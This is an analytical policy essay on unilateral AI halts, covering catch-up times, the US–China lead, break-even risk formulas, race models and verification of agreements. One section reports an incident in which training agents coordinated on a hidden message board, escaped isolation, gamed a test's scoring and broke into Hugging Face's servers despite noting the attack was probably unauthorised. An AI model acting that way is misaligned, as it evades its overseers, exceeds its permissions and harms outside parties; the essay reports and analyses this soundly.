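The follower catches up much sooner if less of its progress comes from diffusion. A follower that gets half its progress from the leader needs about 8.3 months to close the same six-month lead, and one that gets nothing from the leader needs exactly six. In Gan's fuller model, research speeds up as chips accumulate and as better AI models help with the work. Catching up then takes 12 months if diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, 9.1 months at 61% and 7.6 months at 41%. A follower with no diffusion but as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, less than the lead itself, because it would have more chips than the leader had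 when it made the same progress.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Diffusion shrinks to zero as the gap closes, leaving the follower with only the speed of its own research, a. In the example, a is 1 point a month and the leader's normal speed is 4.9, so the leader could slow by almost 80% and still stay ahead.

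In the fuller version, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader could stay ahead by using 0.86% of its computing power for research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader used 0.5%, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

Staying ahead in this sense may not be worth much, because slowing down now reduces how long the leader could later halt completely and still stay ahead. If the leader in the example halved its speed, the gap would shrink towards 11 points, and that time would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

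Growth in computing power also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training models. If both countries paused for a year and the follower then resumed alone, it would need 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The gap would be the same size, but the follower would have many more chips to close it with. A government that estimated the catch-up time at the start of a long pause would have to keep revising it downwards.

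The leader also accumulates chips during the halt. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits for three years and the follower passes it. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster than the follower's. But this result requires the leader to keep building data centres throughout the halt, and Gan leaves out the possibility that investors would not pay for chips that nobody was allowed to train on.

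### Where the twelve months come from

The paper is one economist's preprint, and the 12-month catch-up time is one of its inputs. Gan took that figure and the six-month lead from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by a group of AI forecasters. They put the American lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They gave reasons for thinking that catching up would take longer than the lead, mainly that China copies American work, but the one-year estimate is a judgement.

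Gan then calculates how much diffusion would make both figures true. With a six-month lead, the follower would catch up in a year if 80% of its progress came from diffusion. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

I would not use the model to predict how long a halt could last, but it is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who thinks the United States could halt for a year with a six-month lead has to believe that China gets most of its progress from America. If they think Chinese laboratories make most of their progress independently, they should expect a six-month lead to last little more than six months. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, which starts when models can do all the engineering work in machine learning, a point AI may not yet have reached.

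### How far behind the followers are

Measurements of the lead are easier to find, though they disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Because this is a long-run average, it may not show a recent change.

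Several newer comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, covers only hacking skills. It puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Most leading open models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

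By contrast, the American government's testers placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspected the testing agency of having a political agenda and pointed out that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap.

By the autumn, evidence about the size of the gap conflicted. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap on one benchmark had shrunk to 3% from 15% earlier in the year, with DeepSeek's model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave the best American model 65 points on a different index and the best Chinese one 47, and suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Neither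 a percentage nor a number of points can be converted directly into months, because scores bunch together when the leaders are near the top of a test and spread out again on a harder one. The index that Tom's Hardware used had also recently changed its method in a way that disadvantaged the Chinese models.

The gap between American and Chinese models also looks small just after a Chinese release and large after a few American ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

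Benchmarks may also make the follower look closer than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai's model is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its American competitors, and that many laboratories buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind. These comparisons also include only models that testers can access. American companies have had stronger models in-house than those they sold, so the true lead may be longer than the public one, though Chinese companies may be holding models back as well.

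None of these measurements shows how long a rival would take to catch up with a leader that stopped, because the leader has never stopped. Gan's simple formula gives a rough estimate of that time from the measured leads.

| Lead when the halt begins | No diffusion | Half of progress from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
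| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |

The formula holds the speed of the follower's research constant, so the longer times are probably too long. All of the times are longer than a 90-day halt under the FRONTIER Act but shorter than a two-year halt.

### Chips, distillation and theft

The leader can stay ahead longer by slowing the follower's own research or by making its own work harder to copy. In Gan's fuller model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and halving the rate at which the leader's work spreads to the follower adds about three months.

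American export controls on chips are meant to do the former. Chinese developers got around them by renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, until the Commerce Department tightened its rules on rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion.

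Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a possible Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", of accepting a modest lag in computing power and models for about ten years while building up the country's chip industry. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, is more doubtful about the controls. He thinks Chinese researchers have become so good at adapting models to the hardware they have that American supremacy may not last.

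Anthropic warned in May 2026 that China could overtake America using American computing power. A halt would increase this danger if the government neglected it. Companies that could no longer train new models might buy fewer chips, and chipmakers would look for other customers. Selling to the country behind would speed up its own research, which closes the last part of the gap.

One way to copy a better model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively to American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. A developer could also steal a model or the methods behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so racing to a very powerful model might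 give it to China almost immediately. On that view, a country that slowed down and worked hard on security could have a longer lead than one that kept going.

How long the lead lasts depends partly on the kind of halt. Under a training halt, rivals could keep distilling the models still on sale. A deployment halt would stop rivals from distilling the models it covered, but a spy who got into a developer's systems could steal the stronger models the developer was still building.

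The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and American developers have made it harder to see their models' reasoning, which is valuable for training a copy. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this, and Chinese models appeared to slip, as one would expect if a large share of their progress had been diffusion. However, chips became scarcer and new American models came out at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the slip was due to distillation becoming harder.

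### What China might do in response

In Gan's model, the follower stays on a fixed path whatever the leader does, but a real follower could race harder or slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was certain that China would continue when he said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

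Events in June lend his view some support. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley while the American government was still arguing over how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Z.ai must have done most or all of the model's training before the American order, so its release is weak evidence of how China would react to a halt.

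If China doubled the speed of its own research on the day of the halt, catch-up time in the worked example would fall from 12 months to about eight. On Gan's assumption about computing power, doubling the speed would take four times as many chips, which China would struggle to get under export controls. It might free up some of the chips it already has. China has more than 1,100 language models, according to Lea, and the government could give the best laboratories the computing power that the others now use. It could also move chips from serving customers to research.

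The evidence that China might slow down is mostly about attitudes. Xi Jinping said at the launch of the Beijing-backed World AI Cooperation Organization that AI must always remain under human control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of an association that brings together AI safety work in China. These are signs of concern about the risks, but they don't commit anyone to stopping.

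Z.ai went further and delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 (the files that let others run the model) because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This voluntary delay in releasing a finished model shows that a Chinese company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but not that it would stop training.

In a post widely read as setting out China's terms for talks in September, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for genuine security threats to be distinguished from technological competition. It also said that the United States must first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. A binding American halt would largely meet the second demand. The Center for American Progress says that the Communist Party probably worries most about an American laboratory rushing out something uncontrollable, and believes it has its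 own laboratories under control. If so, an American halt would remove Beijing's greatest worry and might give it less reason to slow its own development.

The measures that would make an American halt last longer could also make China less willing to join it. The Chinese government already sees chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. If the United States stopped training while tightening those controls and restricting access to its research, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that it was trying to preserve its lead. Relaxing the controls to show good faith would leave the United States less time before China caught up.

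I think an American government would be safest planning for China to continue at about its present effort, and treating a Chinese slowdown as a welcome surprise. The AI Futures Project similarly hopes that China would slow down if the United States did, but thinks that otherwise domestic action could gain at most a year or so, after which the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead.

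### Halts by countries that are not in the lead

Most countries have no lead in frontier AI to lose. The United Kingdom is a less clear case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. But DeepMind belongs to an American company. If Britain ordered a training halt, Google could try to move the work to California, and OpenAI and Anthropic would carry on as before. Because Britain is not the world leader, its halt would not hand that position to China, though it would lose jobs and expertise, and perhaps some influence over the technology.

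For the same reason, a British halt would do little to reduce the world's risk. British people would still be exposed to an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. Halting deployment could keep particular products out of the country, as Italy's order kept out ChatGPT, but would not reduce that danger. The usual objection to stopping alone is therefore weak for Britain, but so is the usual reason for doing it, unless a British halt persuaded other countries to follow.

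Gan's equations also imply that a follower that halts temporarily while the leader continues would eventually return to its old distance behind the leader. If the follower in the worked example stopped for six months, it would be about 59 points behind instead of 29. But it would have more to learn from the leader when it started again, and half of the extra distance would disappear in about five months.

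This applies to China as well. If it depends heavily on American work, it would lose less ground in the long run from a temporary halt than Americans tend to assume, provided that American companies didn't become much harder to copy in the meantime. But China would still be exposed to accidents in American laboratories, and it would have to trust that nobody would reach a decisive capability during the halt.

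## When does halting lower the risk even though a rival continues?

A halt lowers the total risk if it reduces the danger from the country's own programme by more than it increases the danger from the rival's. Whether a halt is worth ordering also depends on what the country loses by stopping.

A halt on all use and development can prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving the country's own models. A narrower halt, such as one on deployment alone, prevents less. Neither can prevent the same harms from a rival's models, and a large enough catastrophe abroad would reach the halted country too. A halt may also do harm by letting the rival take the lead and by depriving people of the medicines, software and income that better models would have brought.

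### The evidence of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best evidence that a leading developer's own models can do serious damage even when no foreign rival is involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and offline during training began leaving one another messages on an internal system in May, and one of them reached the internet later that month. An internal team noticed, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what the messages meant. They rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had set up a new board, got back online and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

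*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. They spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting their cheats. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

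Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that its alignment work, which is meant to make models pursue what their developers intend, had failed as badly as its security. OpenAI was not unusually unlucky, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar escapes at Anthropic and dozens of other incidents that the research organisation METR documented across the major AI companies.

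None of this was a catastrophe. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing, and reported no effect on its customers' data. The models were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products have. Outside scrutiny of the attack was limited because, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. So the incidents show that the domestic risk is above zero, but we can't derive a percentage from them.

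They also complicate the case for a halt. OpenAI responded by locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying its largest training runs and tightening the isolation of its tests. The benefit of a government halt is only the risk it would remove beyond what such measures already remove. And OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable soon. The same kind of accident could then happen in laboratories that an American order would not reach.

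### A break-even rule

Let p₁ be the chance that a country's own programme causes a catastrophe, and p₂ the chance that the rival's does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A halt that lowers the domestic risk from p₁ to p₁′ therefore lowers the total by (p₁ − p₁′)(1 − p₂). Let C be the loss from a catastrophe, L the loss from losing the lead, q the amount by which the halt raises the chance of losing it, and B the forgone benefits. The halt pays if

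(p₁ − p₁′)(1 − p₂) × C > q × L + B.

In a purely illustrative case, the domestic and rival programmes each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a halt would cut the domestic chance to 4%. The total risk would then fall from 19% to 13.6%, or by 5.4 percentage points. If losing the lead is 30% as bad as a catastrophe and the halt forgoes no benefits, it is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than 18 points (5.4 / 0.3). If the forgone benefits are worth 1% of a catastrophe, the limit falls to just under 15 points.

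If the rival's programme instead has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same halt lowers the total risk by only three points, from 55% to 52%, and the limit falls to 10 points. A more dangerous rival weakens the case for halting because domestic caution only makes a difference if the rival does not cause a catastrophe anyway. Additional rivals have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are far from the frontier, but each one that reached it would reduce what a single country could achieve by halting.

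The rule can overstate this effect, though, because it counts the full loss of the lead even if a catastrophe also happens, when it would hardly matter who had been ahead. If losing the lead matters only to people who escape catastrophe, both sides of the inequality contain the factor 1 − p₂, which cancels. In the example, if the country would otherwise be sure to keep its lead, the limit becomes about 21 points however dangerous the rival is. This reasoning doesn't apply to forgone benefits, because a country starts to lose them immediately, before anyone knows whether a catastrophe is coming.

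Assuming that the two risks are independent makes the halt look more effective than it is. American and Chinese developers use similar methods, and some Chinese models learn from American ones. If the methods have a hidden flaw, both programmes could fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where each programme would fail exactly when the other did, the halt would leave the total risk in the example unchanged at 10%.

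The halt may also change the rival's risk. If p₂ rose from 10% to 15.6% because the rival hurried to take advantage, the halt would not reduce total risk at all. If p₂ started at 50%, a rise to 53.1% would have the same effect. But p₂ could also fall, because a rival with less American work to copy might reach dangerous capabilities later and have more time to prepare for them.

A temporary halt lowers p₁ for good only if somebody uses the time, for example to improve safeguards or to understand why agents cheat. Otherwise the country meets the same danger a few months later. (The rule also leaves out any duty that does not reduce to expected harm, such as a duty not to build something dangerous oneself.)

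### What a pause does in Gan's simulations

Gan estimates total risk under different policies for the same leader and follower, with a catch-up time of 12 months. Safety research reduces the danger of both using models and training stronger ones. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, and a leader that moves its research computing into safety makes progress on it roughly twice as fast.

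If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, it is 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it is 27%. On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by acting alone. The leader's programme accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in the race, because it reaches dangerous capabilities first. The pause cuts those 67 points to 19. A mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer, and 24 months would cut the risk to 7%.

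The unilateral result depends heavily on what happens when the race ends. In Gan's main version, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For instance, the winner might use that AI to stop the other country's programme. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, and it is a large one, because a country has reason to fear a rival that can shut down its programme.

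Without that assumption, the follower continues until it has also built such AI, and its safety research progresses at half the leader's normal rate. The chance of catastrophe is then 99% with racing and 94% with a unilateral pause.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends both dangers | Risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
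| Pauses for 12 months and gives the computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of computing into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Puts 0.85% into capability research and 25% into safety | 67% | 67% |
| Slows down to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower | 7% | 79% |

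Under the break-even rule, the two versions lead to very different decisions. Suppose again that losing the lead is 30% as bad as a catastrophe, and ignore forgone benefits. A fall in the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29% would justify the pause even if the country were certain to lose its lead. A fall from 99% to 94% would justify it only if the pause added less than 17 points to the chance of losing the lead.

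The follower's safety work can preserve much of the benefit of pausing. If the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate and both programmes run to the end, the risk is 94% with racing and 62% with a unilateral pause. If it keeps researching safety at its slower rate but also adopts half of what the leader learns, the risk with a pause is 47%. A country that halts alone therefore has a selfish reason to publish its safety findings, provided they don't also help the rival build stronger models.

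How the leader uses its computing power matters about as much as whether it pauses. In the main version, a one-year pause lowers the risk to 29% if the leader works on safety, but only to 71% if it turns its research and safety computing over to customers.

Some rules that make the leader's own programme safer increase the global risk. One caps monthly risk, which forces the leader to slow down whenever its models become too dangerous. Another makes researchers work with a model that is some months out of date. If the follower is left out of the calculation, the cap lowers the leader's catastrophe risk from 75% to 65%, and the second rule lowers it to 68%. If the follower is racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the second rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower can then draw level and add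 a similar danger of its own. This result also depends on the winner ending both dangers. If both programmes run to the end anyway, neither rule makes matters worse than racing.

A steady slowdown works better, but the best speed again depends on whether the winner ends the danger from both programmes. If it does, a leader that cuts capability research to 0.85% of its computing power does worse than one that uses 5%, because the follower stays dangerous for longer. If both programmes run to the end, the slower leader does better, partly because the follower has more time to learn about safety.

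These percentages assume the same scenario as the catch-up times. The 75% chance that an unrestrained leader causes a catastrophe comes from an AI Futures Project example, and many people would put it far lower. If the final stretch of AI development takes 36 months instead of 18, racing carries an 87% risk and the best unilateral pause 49%, even when the winner ends both dangers. That pause begins about 15 months into the stretch, so a government that halted at the first sign of trouble would use up its lead too early.

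### How rivals respond to a gap, and to knowing about it

In Gan's model, the follower does not change its safety effort when the leader stops. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that do adjust their precautions to one another. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

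When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, or complete safety. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. If enmity is 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.5 chooses complete safety.

The formula suggests that a temporary halt could be dangerous, although Armstrong and his co-authors do not model halts. If a leader halts until most of its lead is gone and then restarts, it has a rival close behind and a stronger reason to cut corners. A permanent withdrawal could have the opposite effect if there are only two competitors, because the other would have nobody to race.

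Experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged in a simple race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also reacted to their opponent's last move. Governments may not behave like the participants in an experiment, but if they do, a leader's halt might make the rival less inclined to take risks as the gap closes, while the halted country would be tempted to take risks if it fell behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of technology races between states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This result favours a halt that ends while the country is still ahead.

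Knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. In one two-team case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. A strong team that can't see its rival's capability assumes it is probably ahead and takes care, but if it can see that the rival is close, it cuts safety to stay in front.

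Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the earlier model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. A higher score now only improves a team's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A team whose score is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 77% when it is 6. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more.

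Learning where they stand may lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to race harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, this happens above a decisiveness of 6.

A country that doesn't know what its rival has may also rush to close a gap that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, the United States already had 40 of its own.

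These findings suggest that seeing more of a rival's programme can make restraint harder. An American government that believed China was nine months behind, then learned the gap was only two, might cancel a halt and cut its safety testing. But the states in these models can't agree to stop, and they learn only how capable the other side is. If they could verify a halt, they would know that the other side was not advancing, which could remove the reason to hurry even when the two are nearly level. The findings therefore apply more to intelligence about capabilities than to inspection of an agreed limit.

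### If defeat is as bad as catastrophe

The example above assumed that losing the lead is 30% as bad as a catastrophe. A serious opponent of halting alone would reject that figure as too low, because an authoritarian government with far better AI might dominate every other country and might never lose power.

Amodei supplies much of the reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he calls powerful AI in the wrong hands potentially "the ultimate tool of autocracy". A fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and AI surveillance could work out people's private thoughts from widely available data. Past dictatorships needed the cooperation of many people, who could withdraw it, but a government with these tools might not need it. Amodei is writing mostly about governments, including democracies, that use AI against their own citizens,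 but a foreign conqueror could use the same tools.

On this view L equals C, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The break-even limit in the example falls from 18 points to 5.4, or from 10 points to 3 with the more dangerous rival. A halt would then have to prevent at least one point of catastrophe risk for every point it added to the risk of defeat, and more than one if the forgone benefits are included. Someone who held this view and thought a year's halt would probably lose the lead could accept everything OpenAI has reported about its agents and still oppose the halt.

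But a country that lost the lead might not be defeated. Its rival would still have to turn better models into overwhelming power, choose to use it, and succeed before the halted country recovered. If a lost lead led to permanent domination three times in ten, and that domination were as bad as a catastrophe, L would again be 30% of C. So the disagreement depends on both how likely a lost lead is to become a permanent defeat and how bad that defeat would be. A short halt that left the country slightly behind would carry less of this risk than a long one.

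The claim that the rival is reckless also weakens the opposing case. A government that loses control of its AI cannot use it to rule the world, so someone who thinks the rival has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe should fear permanent domination only in the other 50% of cases.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list police-state oppression and extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of AI. They think humanity can probably survive those, but do not think it could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They admit that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead and create some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more.

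Even so, they do not recommend halting alone, which they think might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up. If the rival is almost certain to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, p₂ is close to 100%, and the halt hardly changes the total risk. People who are extremely worried about AI can therefore have a weaker case for a unilateral halt than people moderately worried about it, unless the extra months would help bring about an agreement.

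A Chinese official could make the same calculation about an American victory, because a United States with far superior AI might be able to hold China back permanently. If each government considers the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe, each has a break-even limit of a few points, and both are likely to keep going even when they fear their own models.

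## How much of a rival's AI development can be detected or verified?

A government can learn roughly how many chips and data centres a rival has without the rival's help, but much less about how the rival uses them. It usually needs the rival's consent to learn that, and it would also need technology that nobody has finished developing to do so without exposing trade secrets.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants an international halt, has published two broad surveys of verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers checks on chips, large training runs and model tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds 28 ways to enforce limits on research. The institute has a reason to hope that verification will work, but Scher and Thiergart admit that most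 of the methods they describe still need years of development.

| Method | Rival's consent | What it can establish | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and informants | Not needed | That a particular project exists | In use | Money and danger to sources |
| Satellite images and power use | Not needed | That a large data centre exists and is running | In use | Fairly low |
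| Chip sales records | Not needed for imported chips | Roughly how many chips a country has bought | Partly ready | Chipmakers' cooperation |
| Tests of published models | Not needed | The least that a rival can do | In use | Low |
| Declarations | Needed | What the rival claims | Could start now | Low |
| Audits and inspections | Needed | What declared sites and staff are doing | Simple forms could start now | Exposed secrets |
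| Monitoring built into chips | Needed | Where chips are or what they are doing | Mostly years away | Development and new hardware |

### What outsiders can see for themselves

Very large data centres are the easiest part of a rival's AI development to detect. They cover a lot of land and can draw hundreds of megawatts, so satellite images and signs of power use reveal many of them. Neither shows what the chips inside are computing. If China ordered a halt to training, its data centres would keep running models for customers, so they would look much the same from above.

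Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so the size of a single building is becoming less informative, but AI chips come from a small number of factories. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the leading chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the chips each country declares.

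But American sales records cover a shrinking part of the Chinese market. Bessent said after the November summit that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Export controls encourage this shift to domestic chips, so they may reduce how much of China's computing power the United States can see. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls also help verification, because fewer governments need to take part if fewer countries have advanced chips.

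Testing a published model gives a minimum for what its developer can do. An appropriations act for the 2026 financial year gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million to test China's frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). Such tests miss unreleased models and can only be done after a model is finished. Suppose a leading country that halted could stay ahead for 12 months, as in Gan's scenario. If it didn't learn that its rival had kept going until the rival published a model eight months into the halt, it would have four months left to respond.

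Intelligence agencies can look for people instead, and can trace hiring and chip rentals. Scher thinks the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to watch many of the most likely candidates. An informant can reveal far more than a satellite, and a foreign government can reward one without the rival's consent. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests asylum for the informant's family might also help.

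A secret AI project would probably be harder to find than a secret weapons programme. Chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace, and AI research needs relatively few chips.

### What a rival would have to allow

Declarations are the easiest of the cooperative methods to use. A government could list its chips, data centres and training runs, or several employees from different parts of a laboratory could sign a statement that no forbidden research was going on. A declaration alone is not proof, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check.

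Some inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially rely on this kind of physical access. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, it would forbid any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

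Establishing what the chips in a monitored site are doing is harder. One approach is compute accounting, in which inspectors check the owner's record of each job until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's work. If a forbidden run could be spread over a year, they would have to account for 99.7% of the year's work.

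Inspectors could expose false records by rerunning some of the recorded jobs. But both governments would first have to trust the computers used for the reruns, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another option is to limit what the chips can do. For example, inspectors could allow a group of 128 chips to exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still be used to answer text requests, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building and equipment but would not have to read any code, which makes this one of the more promising methods for a training halt.

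Verifying limits on research would require giving inspectors much more access to laboratories. Scher's list of methods includes resident auditors, like those at American nuclear power plants, and monitoring software on researchers' computers. AI systems could also check all new code and report only possible violations, but someone would have to make sure that they were given the right code and could not be fooled. Scher also considers international search warrants and short-notice inspections for undeclared projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand inspections of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

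Monitoring devices in or beside the chips could make verification less intrusive. The time a chip takes to respond to servers in different parts of the world could show roughly where it is. A secure processor attached to the chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared, without revealing those contents to an inspector. Similar technology could confirm that the model that inspectors test is the one the developer uses.

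In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They also warned that current chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. In August 2026 opponents of a slowdown still predicted years of further research. Choussat and Khoja did not dispute this, but argued that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for that research.

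### Which halts are easiest to check

A deployment halt is the easiest to check, because anyone can test whether a withdrawn model is still available. A training halt is harder, but the largest runs need so many chips that inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. Internal use is difficult to judge from outside, since a data centre that serves a developer's own staff looks like one that serves customers.

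A research halt is the hardest to verify. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the new methods used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That total is a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty would start to monitor training runs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

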